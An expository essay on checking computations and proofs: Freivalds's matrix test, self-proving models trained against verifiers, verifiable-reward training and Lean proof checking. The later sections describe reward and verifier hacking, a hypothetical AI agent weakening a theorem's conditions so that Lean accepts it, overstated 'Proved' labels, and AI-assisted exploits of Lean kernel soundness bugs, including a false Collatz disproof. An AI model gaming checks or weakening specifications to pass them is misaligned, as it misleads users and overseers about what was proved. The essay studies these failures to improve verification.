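The time hierarchy theorem also can't show that matrix multiplication is hard. Its proof constructs one particular problem that is hard, and any other problem needs its own proof. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81.

A widely shared belief that a problem is hard can be wrong. The exponential time hypothesis, from 1999, was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for n variables, with some constant c above zero. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, as Fortnow and Gasarch's blog explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

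### Checking a product without computing it

A checker may be able to verify the result of a task that it doesn't have time to perform. Matrix multiplication is the standard example. Freivalds's test checks whether AB = C by comparing A(Br) with Cr for a random vector r, which takes only three matrix-vector products and never computes AB.

To bound the error, let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has some nonzero entry D_ij. The test accepts only if every coordinate of Dr is zero, and coordinate i is

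$$(Dr)_i = D_{ij}\,r_j + \sum_{k\neq j} D_{ik}\,r_k .$$

Once the other coordinates of r are fixed, the sum on the right is a constant S. The expression is S for r_j = 0 and S + D_ij for r_j = 1. These can't both be zero, which gives the bound of 1/2.

Let A be the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product AB has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose a model returns 51 instead of 50.

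| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | accept |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | accept |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | reject |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | reject |

Two of the four vectors expose the error, so this example meets the bound of 1/2 exactly. If we choose each coordinate of r from a million different numbers, a single run accepts a wrong matrix with probability at most one in a million, because the equation S + D_ij·r_j = 0 has at most one solution for r_j.

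For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the costs are as follows.

| Method | Multiplications | Chance of accepting a wrong product |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook recomputation | 1,000 billion | 0 |
| One run, zeros and ones | 0.3 billion | at most 1/2 |
| Twenty runs, zeros and ones | 6 billion | below one in a million |
| One run, a million possible values | 0.3 billion | at most one in a million |

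At a billion multiplications a second, recomputation takes about 17 minutes and a single run takes 0.3 seconds.

The difference could matter even to an agent without tools. Suppose the matrices are 100 by 100 and the agent writes out every multiplication at 20 tokens each. The schoolbook method takes 20 million tokens, while one run of the test takes 600,000, which fits in a context window of a million tokens. The agent would still have to do the arithmetic correctly, and r would have to come from a real source of randomness, because the bound fails if the prover can predict r.

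### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Until November 2026, a faster multiplication method could still have closed most of this gap. The *exponent of matrix multiplication*, ω, is the smallest power of n that the number of operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices can approach. It is at least 2, because the product has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (Gasarch, 2026) lists the upper bounds on ω, including Strassen's 2.807 in 1969, 2.376 in 1990 and 2.371177 in August 2026. OpenAI lowered the bound to 9/4 in October, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm with the same exponent. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) re-derives the bound for every field, meaning every number system with the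 usual four operations.

On 24 November OpenAI proved that no matrix multiplication algorithm can have an exponent below 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the proof, which works by contradiction. If some algorithm beat 9/4 by a fixed margin, one could use it to repeatedly compress networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. The compression would eventually make the networks smaller than a minimum size that OpenAI established separately.

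The paper also gives a bound for each size. Even if additions cost nothing, no arithmetic circuit can compute the product of two n-by-n matrices with fewer than n^(9/4)/2 multiplications and divisions, for any n from 2 upwards. Freivalds's test uses fewer as soon as

$$3n^2 < \tfrac{1}{2}\,n^{9/4}, \quad\text{that is, } n > 6^4 = 1{,}296 .$$

At n = 10,000, the test needs 300 million multiplications, while any circuit that computes the product needs at least 500 million.

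The proof assumes an arithmetic circuit, which adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides exact numbers but can't look at their individual digits. Each operation counts the same however many digits the numbers have. Real computers work on bits, as Boolean circuits do. In *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Gasarch notes that nobody has proved a corresponding bound for Boolean circuits, so a method using close to n² operations remains possible there.

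OpenAI used the proof assistant Lean to check the exponent in a version of the model without division, but the explicit bound n^(9/4)/2 comes only from the written paper. Go Check Yourself (2026) independently rebuilt the Lean proof in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, and two separate checking programs accepted it. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (Zhou, 2026) already uses the exact value to derive further results.

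An exponent also leaves out constant factors, which can be enormous. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), OpenAI's original argument for the upper bound gives "no competitive finite matrix size", so it doesn't identify any size at which the new method is faster. Practical software still uses the schoolbook method or relatives of Strassen's, so checking saves more than the proved minimum.

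### What remains of the argument

Any fixed budget excludes some tasks. A model that can write only a million tokens can't list 1,048,576 strings, however well its developers train it. The hierarchy theorem shows that for any bound a developer sets on how running time grows with input size, some problems with one-word answers need more time, even if the bound includes reasoning tokens and calls to other programs. As far as anyone knows, some checks also take a lot of computation, such as confirming that a travelling salesperson's route is the shortest, since that claim concerns every other route.

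An unaided model also gives no reliable warning when a task needs more computation than it can perform. A conventional program that needs more time keeps running, so the user can see that it hasn't finished. A transformer performs a fixed number of operations and then outputs a token, even if the task needed more, and a reasoning model that reaches its token limit may still give an answer. Training that rewards guessing makes a model less likely to say "I don't know". A user who asks for a matrix product then gets a matrix that looks the same whether or not the model did the arithmetic, and has to run something like Freivalds's test to check it.

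## A small model trained to prove its greatest common divisors

Freivalds's test needs only the two matrices and the claimed product. For many other tasks, a fast check also needs extra information, which whoever did the calculation has to supply. One example is finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest whole number that divides both. If a model answers 21 for 1,071 and 462, a verifier can easily confirm that 21 divides both numbers, but it also has to rule out every larger common divisor. Amit and colleagues trained a small language model to send the missing information along with its answer, and they call such a model *self-proving*. They released the work in 2024 and presented it at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*.

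### The proof system

The proof is a pair of whole numbers, possibly negative, called *Bézout coefficients*. The verifier receives the inputs x₀ and x₁, the claimed answer y and the coefficients z₀ and z₁. It accepts if y is positive, y divides both x₀ and x₁, and

$$y = z_0x_0 + z_1x_1 .$$

For 1,071 and 462, the coefficients −3 and 7 work, because −3,213 + 3,234 = 21. The table shows what happens to other answers, even if the prover picks the best possible coefficients.

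| Claimed y | Divides both numbers? | Can equal z₀·1,071 + z₁·462? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | yes | yes, with −3 and 7 | accept |
| 7 | yes | no, every such sum is a multiple of 21 | reject |
| 42 | no, 1,071 leaves a remainder of 21 | yes, with −6 and 14 | reject |
| −21 | yes | yes, with 3 and −7 | reject, not positive |

The same reasoning works for any two positive numbers. Let g be their true greatest common divisor. Since g divides x₀ and x₁, it divides every sum z₀x₀ + z₁x₁. If y is positive and equals such a sum, it is a multiple of g and so at least g. If y also divides both inputs, it is a common divisor and so at most g. A y that meets all these conditions must therefore equal g. The argument doesn't depend on how the prover found the coefficients, so the soundness error s is zero. Amit and colleagues leave the requirement that y be positive implicit, but a program has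 to check it.

Completeness requires that suitable coefficients always exist, and the Euclidean algorithm finds them. It divides the larger number by the smaller, then the smaller by the remainder, and so on until nothing is left over:

$$\begin{aligned}1{,}071 &= 2\cdot 462 + 147\\ 462 &= 3\cdot 147 + 21\\ 147 &= 7\cdot 21 + 0\end{aligned}$$

The last remainder before zero, 21, is the greatest common divisor. The second line gives 21 = 462 − 3·147, and replacing 147 with 1,071 − 2·462 gives 21 = −3·1,071 + 7·462.

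The verifier performs two multiplications, an addition and two divisions, however long the numbers are. The Euclidean algorithm needs up to 18 divisions for numbers below 10,000, and more for longer ones. The verifier saves only a modest amount of computation, because the numbers shrink as the algorithm runs, which makes the later divisions quick.

### Verifiability

A trained model won't always find the right answer or a valid proof, so Amit and colleagues measure how often it succeeds. Let V be a verifier, μ a distribution of inputs and P_θ a model that first outputs y and then answers V's questions about it. The model's *Verifiability* is

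$$\mathrm{ver}_{V,\mu}(\theta) = \Pr_{x\sim\mu,\; y\sim P_\theta(x)}\big(V \text{ accepts } y \text{ after interacting with } P_\theta\big),$$

where the probability also covers the random choices in the interaction. A model is *β-Self-Proving* if its Verifiability is at least β.

The definition doesn't mention the correct answer, but soundness makes the connection. Let α be the model's accuracy under μ. V accepts an output either when it is correct, which happens with probability at most α, or when it is wrong, which happens with probability at most s. So

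$$\beta \le \alpha + s, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \alpha \ge \beta - s .$$

A β-Self-Proving model is therefore at least (β − s)-correct. A more careful count gives a better bound when s is large. V can accept a wrong output only when the model produces one, so the probability that V accepts a wrong output is at most s(1 − α), and α is at least (β − s)/(1 − s). With β at 96% and s at 1/2, the first bound guarantees an accuracy of 46% and the second guarantees 92%. With s at zero, both give 96%. Accuracy gives no lower bound on β, because a model can be right every time without ever producing a proof.

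The verifier guarantees soundness in the worst case, whereas Verifiability is one model's average over one distribution. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) describes this combination as standard soundness with a relaxed, distributional form of completeness. Developers can't expect training to produce a prover that succeeds on every input.

A user can rely on any answer that passes the check for greatest common divisors, even if the question is unlike those in μ. An adversary who knows the model's weaknesses can send only questions whose answers the model can't prove. The user then gets no verified answers, but the check still never accepts a wrong one. After a rejection, the user can safely ask the model to try again any number of times, because s is zero.

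### Learning from accepted transcripts

Amit and colleagues propose two training methods. The first, *Transcript Learning*, trains a model on transcripts of successful interactions. Each transcript contains an answer y, followed by each of the verifier's questions with the prover's reply. For greatest common divisors, the verifier asks no questions, so the transcript is just 21, −3, 7. In longer dialogues, the model sees the questions as context but learns to produce only the answer and the replies.

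Let α_s be the probability that the model gives to the prover's token number s in an accepted transcript, given everything before it. The product of these probabilities is the chance that the model reproduces the prover's whole side of the transcript. If there are three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, that chance is 36%. After each transcript, the method changes the parameters by

$$\theta \;\leftarrow\; \theta + \lambda\Big(\prod_s \alpha_s\Big)\sum_s \nabla_\theta \log \alpha_s ,$$

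where λ sets the size of the step and ∇_θ is the gradient, the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. The expression after λ equals the gradient of the product, so each step raises the chance of reproducing the transcript.

The average of this chance over inputs and transcripts is the *agreement* A(θ). It can't exceed the Verifiability, because V accepts whenever the model reproduces an accepted transcript. It can be lower, because different coefficients can prove the same answer. For example, a model that sends 19 and −44 to prove that 21 is correct for 1,071 and 462 passes the check but doesn't match a transcript that contains −3 and 7.

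If a conventional program can act as the honest prover in reasonable time, as in doubly-efficient interactive proofs, a developer can run it on sample inputs and record the transcripts for training. Otherwise, it may be possible to choose the proof first and build the question around it. For example, some cryptographic systems need a prime p together with the prime factors of p − 1. Factoring p − 1 can be very hard for a large p, but a program can start with the factors. It might pick 2, 3, 5 and 7, multiply them to get 210, add 1 and confirm that 211 is prime. Amit and colleagues warn that a model trained on such examples may learn patterns specific to the program that generated them and fail on questions from other sources.

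Efficiency is the reason to train a model when an honest prover already exists, according to *Self-proving LLM (contd.)*, Zhao and Kang's (2026) notes on a lecture by Orr Paradise, one of the paper's authors. An honest prover must handle every possible input, including the hardest, while a model needs to handle only those that are likely under μ. Running the model may therefore take less compute than running the honest prover, though the developer must first spend resources on the transcripts and the training.

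### Learning from the verifier's decisions

*Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback*, or RLVF, doesn't need a collection of transcripts. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, using a reward for good results. In RLVF, the reward is acceptance by the verifier:

1. Draw an input x from μ and let the model output an answer y.
2. Run the verifier, with the model replying to its questions.
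3. If the verifier accepts, adjust θ to make the model's answer and replies more likely. If it rejects, leave θ unchanged.

The adjustment in step 3 is λ times the sum, over the model's own tokens, of ∇_θ log of each token's probability. On average, this raises the Verifiability. The Verifiability is the total probability of all transcripts that V accepts, averaged over inputs, and the gradient of a probability p is p times the gradient of log p. Sampling transcripts from the model supplies the factor p, and ignoring rejected transcripts restricts the sum to those that V accepts. Verifiers are ordinary programs that return yes or no, and the method never has to differentiate them.

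The reward is a single bit at the end of the interaction, and the verifier doesn't indicate which reply went wrong. A model with a Verifiability of one in a million would produce a useful example about once in a million attempts, and a model with a Verifiability of zero would never learn. Amit and colleagues therefore start with Transcript Learning and switch to RLVF once the model can prove some of its answers.

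### A convergence theorem

For Transcript Learning, Amit and colleagues also prove how many transcripts are enough, under four assumptions:

- The agreement A(θ) is concave, so that the method can't get stuck on a peak lower than the highest one.
- The gradient of the log-probability of any token has length at most B_Lip.
- Some parameters θ* of length less than B_Norm achieve an agreement of at least 1 − ε/2.
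- The prover sends at most C tokens in total.

The expected Verifiability after training is then at least 1 − ε if the number of transcripts N satisfies

$$N \ge \frac{4\,C^2\,B_{\mathrm{Norm}}^2\,B_{\mathrm{Lip}}^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The proof uses a standard result on gradient methods for concave functions. On average, the trained model's agreement is at most C·B_Lip·B_Norm/√N below that of θ*, which is ε/2 for the smallest allowed N. The other ε/2 comes from θ* itself. Halving ε requires four times as many transcripts. Doubling the length of the proofs does too, so developers have a reason to prefer short proofs.

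Concavity is a severe restriction that neural networks generally don't satisfy. A can't be concave for all values of θ unless it is constant, because any other concave function eventually falls below zero, and a probability can't be negative. At best, the theorem describes training within a limited region of θ, and it doesn't explain the results for the transformer below. Amit and colleagues leave a similar theorem for RLVF to future work.

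### Adding steps of the Euclidean algorithm

An honest prover sends only what the verifier needs, but a model may learn the proof more easily if it first writes out some of the calculation. Amit and colleagues call these steps an *annotation*. For greatest common divisors, the annotation records each stage of the extended Euclidean algorithm, the version that also computes the coefficients. The stages for 1,071 and 462 are as follows.

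| Stage | Current number r | Coefficient s of 1,071 | Quotient q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,071 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 462 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 147 | 1 | 7 |
| End | 21 | −3 | |

In every row, r is s times 1,071 plus some multiple of 462. Each new s is the s two rows above minus the product of the quotient and the s in the row above, so the last s is 0 − 3·1 = −3. The coefficient of 462 is then (21 + 3·1,071)/462 = 7.

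The model outputs 21 first, then the three stages and finally −3 and 7. A simple program removes the stages before the proof reaches the verifier, so mistakes in them can't affect soundness, and the check takes no more computation than before. Because the stages come after the answer, 21, they can only help the model find the coefficients, by letting it spread the calculation over more tokens, as a reasoning model does.

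### The experiment

Amit and colleagues trained a transformer with 6.3 million parameters, tiny by current standards, from scratch on this one task. They drew the numbers from a log-uniform distribution between 1 and 10,000, in which a number is about as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 1,000 and 10,000. Training with transcripts took 100,000 steps of 1,024 examples each. They tested each model on 1,000 pairs that were not in the training data. The table gives correctness and Verifiability from the paper, and the last two columns are calculated from those figures.

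| Training | Correctness | Verifiability | Right but unproved | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only (baseline) | 99.8% | none | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% | 38.5% | 1.2% |
| Transcript Learning, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% | 20.6% | 1.1% |
| Annotated Transcript Learning | 98.6% | 96.0% | 2.6% | 1.4% |

Because s is zero, every accepted answer is correct, and subtracting Verifiability from correctness gives the share of answers that are right but unproved. Of 1,000 answers from the annotated model, the verifier would accept about 960 and reject about 40, of which 26 are right and 14 wrong. The baseline makes only two errors in 1,000, but its user cannot tell which two. A user of the annotated model accepts slightly lower accuracy in exchange for knowing that about 960 particular answers are correct.

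A rejection is weak evidence that the answer is wrong. About two-thirds of the annotated model's rejected answers are correct, as are 97% of those from the model trained with plain Transcript Learning. The plain model could compute the greatest common divisor far more often than it could prove its answer correct.

The difference may come from how the numbers are written. Amit and colleagues used base 210, following François Charton, who found that transformers most easily learn common divisors built from prime factors of the base. Since 210 = 2·3·5·7, the last digit of a number shows whether each of these primes divides it. In base 210, 1,071 has the digits 5 and 21, and 462 has the digits 2 and 42. The last digits, 21 and 42, share the factors 3 and 7, so a model can get 21 from them without running the Euclidean algorithm. The last digits don't show whether 13 is a common factor, so a model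 that relied only on them would get every pair with that factor wrong. There is probably no comparable shortcut for the coefficients. Amit and colleagues trained models with 68 different bases and found that bases with more distinct prime factors gave higher Verifiability, but only by a few percentage points.

They also tested whether the annotated models merely copied the steps of the algorithm. They capped the annotations at T stages per example. The pair 46 and 39 needs five stages, so with T at 3 the model has to produce the coefficients −11 and 13 from the third stage, without the last two. A model that only copied steps would fail on every pair that needs more than T stages. For every T they tried, the annotated model proved more answers than copying alone would allow, and larger values of T gave higher Verifiability.

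RLVF took four million steps and more than a month on one graphics processor, while the annotated runs took about 75 minutes each. Amit and colleagues could do only one RLVF run, so the 78.3% may depend partly on chance. The 96.0% has a sampling error of about 1.2 percentage points from the 1,000 test questions alone. That figure also applies only to the log-uniform distribution. If a user picked numbers uniformly from the same range, 90% would have four digits, and the model's success rate at proving its answers could be quite different, though the verifier's guarantee would stay the same.

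### One verifier for each task

Nobody needs a neural network to compute greatest common divisors, because the Euclidean algorithm does it correctly in a few lines of code and a tiny fraction of a second. The experiment shows that a model can learn to prove its answers, but not that this is the best way to solve any practical problem. Self-proving models would be more useful for tasks where answers are hard to find but easy to check. Amit and colleagues point out that programs that write formal proofs for a proof assistant already fit the definition.

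To extend the method to a new task, someone has to devise a proof system, write the verifier and prove it sound. Some tasks have no proof system. For example, a model can't prove a stranger's birthday unless the verifier can consult a record. A developer then has to collect accepted transcripts, or at least enough to start RLVF, and train a model for that verifier. *Self-Proving Models* (Paradise, 2026) lists as an open problem whether one model could learn to satisfy a whole class of verifiers, taking the verifier as part of its input.

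### Verifiable rewards in training and in use

A method very similar to RLVF is now common in training large language models. In November 2024, six months after Amit and colleagues released their paper, *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, as the final stage of training for a family of open models. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes that stage as a precursor of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. Amit and colleagues regard RLVR as an implementation of RLVF with an added penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The two share the same basic update, but that alone doesn't show that one grew out of the other, because RLVF is, as Amit and colleagues note, an instance of policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method from the 1990s.

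RLVR improves a model's average performance, but it gives no guarantee if the check stops when training ends. In the greatest-common-divisor experiment, a user who didn't run the verifier would get about 14 wrong answers in 1,000 from the annotated model, however reliable the verifier had been during training. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes, self-proving models differ from most related work because the verifier checks each answer when the model is in use. Many RLVR checks can't do this. For mathematics problems, they often compare the model's answer with a stored correct one, which a user with a new problem doesn't have.

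Other checks could run on every reply, and their results show how many errors remain after training. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) used RLVR to train an eight-billion-parameter model to obey constraints such as a maximum number of sentences, each checked by a short Python function. On a benchmark whose 25 types of constraint had all appeared in training, the share of instructions the model followed rose from 81.1% to 92.2%. On a second benchmark, with 58 new types, it rose from 25.5% to only 44.6%. Running the functions on each reply would catch the remaining violations, but only of constraints for which someone had written a function.

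A reply can pass such a check and still be poor. When Pyatkin and colleagues asked for replies such as a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice, the trained models tended to prioritize the constraint over the recipe. The eight-billion-parameter model's score on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. The functions verified only the constraint, so the reward didn't depend on whether the recipe was usable.

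Training can also exploit errors in the verifier. RLVF makes the model more likely to produce outputs that the verifier accepts, and these are sure to be correct, proved answers only if the verifier is sound. Suppose a programmer forgets to require that y be positive. The verifier then accepts −21 for 1,071 and 462, and whenever the model outputs it with the coefficients 3 and −7, training makes that output more likely. Paradise observes that the verifiers used in such training "have rarely been provably sound" and lists *verifier hacking*, the exploitation of such errors, as a problem for further research.

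*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a way to get verifiers for many tasks without writing each by hand. A larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a separate verifier for each of several thousand mathematical statements, and a smaller model learned to produce counterexamples that pass them. Since nobody had proved these verifiers sound, one of the paper's authors independently judged 177 of the trained models' outputs, including 101 that the verifiers had accepted. The author traced no mistake to a faulty verifier and found no sign of verifier hacking. By the 3/n rule for samples without errors, we can be 95% confident that at most about 3% of such accepted outputs were wrongly accepted because of a faulty verifier. This bound does not extend to the outputs of other provers.

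## Theorems and programs checked by a proof assistant

A check based on Bézout coefficients works only for greatest common divisors, but a *proof assistant* can check a proof of any statement written in its formal language, from 2 + 2 = 4 to the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians mostly use one called Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. In 2026 AI systems wrote Lean proofs of some of the most famous theorems in mathematics, and several of these proofs are millions of lines long.

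### A statement, a proof and a kernel

*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) quotes the exact definition of a proof that David Hilbert gave about a century ago. Under this definition, a proof is a list of formal statements that ends with the theorem. Each statement must be either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier ones, A and "A implies B". A program can check such a list line by line without interpreting the statements.

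Lean applies the same idea to a different logic, *type theory*, in which every expression has a type. The number 5 has the type "natural number", and the type of a proof is the statement that it proves. To check a proof, a small part of Lean called the *kernel* works out the proof's type and compares it with the statement. The rest of Lean, like any AI model that writes Lean proofs, only produces candidate proofs for the kernel to check. In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026), de Moura says that users therefore need to trust only the kernel, and that they can also export a proof and run other checkers on it.

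Mickus and Petkevičius (2026), in *ProofVMM*, use a simple inequality as an example:

$$\text{for all real } a, b:\quad a\ge 0 \text{ and } b\ge 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \sqrt{ab}\le \frac{a+b}{2}.$$

The proof starts from (√a − √b)² ≥ 0, which holds because a square is never negative. Multiplying out gives a − 2√(ab) + b ≥ 0, and rearranging gives the inequality. In Lean, the proof uses general theorems from Mathlib, the community's library, and the kernel checks that each one applies. For instance, replacing √a·√b with √(ab) requires that a and b are not negative. An author who can't yet prove a step can write "sorry" in its place. The file still compiles, but Lean can list everything a theorem assumes, including the missing step. A finished proof normally depends on only three standard axioms.

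A Lean proof is a certificate, and Lean's kernel is the verifier. The kernel makes no random choices, so the soundness error is zero if the logic is consistent and the kernel implements it correctly. A user can then let a model generate a million attempts and keep any that pass. Completeness is impossible for arithmetic, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of arithmetic axioms that a program can list leaves some true statements without a proof.

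### The cost of checking and of finding a proof

A program can check a proof in Hilbert's sense in time polynomial in the proof's length. In Lean, length is a poor guide to checking time, because the kernel also runs computations that the proof invokes. Naskrecki's *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* shows a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 that amounts to an instruction to evaluate the claim. A similar proof that 1,000,003 is prime could be just as short, but the kernel would have to do the divisions.

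Finding a proof is harder than checking one. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols is a problem in NP, since the proof is a certificate that a program can check in time polynomial in n and the length of the statement. It is also one of the hardest problems in NP, because any NP question can be turned into a statement of the form "some certificate passes this check". If such a certificate exists, writing out the certificate and the steps of the check gives a fairly short proof. Otherwise the statement is false, and a consistent system can't prove it. A polynomial-time method for finding proofs of bounded length would therefore show that P = NP.

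Without a bound on proof length, no program can decide for every statement whether it has a proof. If a computable function B gave a length B(m) within which every theorem of m symbols had a proof, a program could decide whether a statement is a theorem by trying every text up to that length. For statements of the form "program p eventually stops", this would solve the *halting problem*. If p stops, a record of its run proves that it does. If p never stops, the statement is false and has no proof, provided that the axioms prove only true statements of this kind. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, so no such B exists. A failed search for a proof, however long, therefore does not by itself show that a statement has none.

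These limits apply to AI provers too, but a prover that cannot handle every theorem can still succeed on the ones people ask about. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic's models formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines. In the same month, OpenAI published a 166-page proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up, along with a Lean version. The formalisation took OpenAI 17 hours, while Cook (2026) estimates in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that people would have needed 132,800 hours, at a guessed 800 hours a page.

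Checking takes far less time than this. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, written with the AI model Claude. Sutherland (2026) exported the proof to a 61.6-gigabyte file in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. One checker accepted it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another took 28 minutes on 80. A third stopped on five of the 175,187 modules because they required long computations, but accepted them once Sutherland raised its step limit.

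### Four questions about a Lean proof

When OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026, about 45% came with Lean code. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. But a paper's Lean code doesn't necessarily prove what the paper claims. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard examined the release in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) and found that, of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

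Buzzard proposes four questions to ask of any Lean proof, especially one written by AI. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four for Alpöge's proof the day after he released it.

| Question | Answer for the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the informal one? | The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it. |
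| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof. |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools confirmed that it does. |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted it. |

The first question can be tricky even for a short statement. Xena gives this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$\text{for all natural numbers } a,b,c,n:\quad n\ge 3 \;\Rightarrow\; a^n+b^n\ne c^n .$$

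The statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0. When a, b and c are all 0 and n = 3, both sides are 0. Lean still compiles it, because a statement only has to be well-typed to compile.

Someone would soon notice this mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement weaker is more dangerous. Mickus and Petkevičius imagine an AI agent that changes the conditions a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0 in the inequality about square roots to a ≥ 1 and b ≥ 1. The kernel would accept the proof, but the theorem would no longer cover a = 1/2. They also audited a campaign to formalise faster algorithms for multiplying integers. Five of its ten projects were labelled "Proved", but two of those five had proved only special cases with fixed constants.

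Some formal statements depend on so many definitions that reading them takes a lot of work. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills hundreds of articles. To understand the formal statement, a reader has to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully. He considers the proof itself by far the best evidence that the definitions are right. The proof is good evidence that no mistake in the definitions makes the statement false, but a mistake could still make the statement weaker than the intended theorem.

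AI models can help to compare a formal statement with its source, but they make mistakes. In tests that Mickus and Petkevičius cite, 17.9% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's verdicts that a paper's claim had been formalised were wrong because the formal statement was weaker than the claim. GPT-6 Sol never made that mistake, but it recognised only 52.4% of the claims that had been formalised. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) argues that no mechanical check can fully establish that a formal statement matches an informal question. A program can compare a formal statement only with another formal statement, so someone must first formalise the question, and the same doubt then applies to that version. A person therefore has to make the final judgement. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), language models wrote all of the Lean code, but the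 research team and an author of the original proof audited the main theorem and every definition it depends on.

The other three questions can mostly be answered by running software. Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. For the third question, a user can run Comparator, which is available from Lean's package index, Reservoir. The user supplies a short file with the intended statement and a list of permitted axioms, and Comparator checks that the long file proves exactly that statement using only those axioms. The fourth question depends on whether the kernel is correct.

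### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a purported disproof in Lean, produced with AI assistance. The proof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language.

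The disproof needed two unrelated programming errors, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. A data type in Lean can have parameters that its definition doesn't use. In some types nested inside others, Lean's kernel dropped an unused parameter before checking it, so a malformed expression there could go undetected. The old version of nanoda did check that expression, but a separate error caused it to skip checking a type's name. The disproof used an expression that Lean's kernel never examined and the old nanoda accepted.

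On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", a statement that is false by definition. Every statement follows from "False", so the error would have let someone "prove" anything. The developers had a fix ready an hour after the report. Someone else had already found the nanoda error, and nanoda's developers had repaired it a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the earlier report.

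An ordinary mistake in a proof couldn't have triggered the kernel error. Lean's front end catches the malformed expressions that cause it, so someone had to write a program that passed one directly to the kernel. But soundness has to hold against every prover, and AI agents are now good at finding ways around the front end. Patrick Hulin had found another kernel error a few days earlier with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the release notes of Lean (2026). An OpenAI system specialised in cybersecurity then found several more.

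Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, blames Lean's design in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), arguing that it puts too much into the kernel. He also knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that a proof assistant's own kernel had accepted. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the errors found by OpenAI's system. This is evidence that a second checker helps, although researchers had gone looking for these errors, and none came from a published false proof. The second checker must also be independent. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same error as Lean's kernel because its author had copied that part of the design.

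### Verified kernels and what trust still rests on

In October 2026 Lean began to ship with four additional kernels, and a single command runs them all on a project. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes two new ones, con-leche and con-ron. Claude wrote con-leche under close human supervision, along with a proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory. No false theorem can have such a model, so if set theory is consistent, con-leche can't accept a proof of "False". It checks all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

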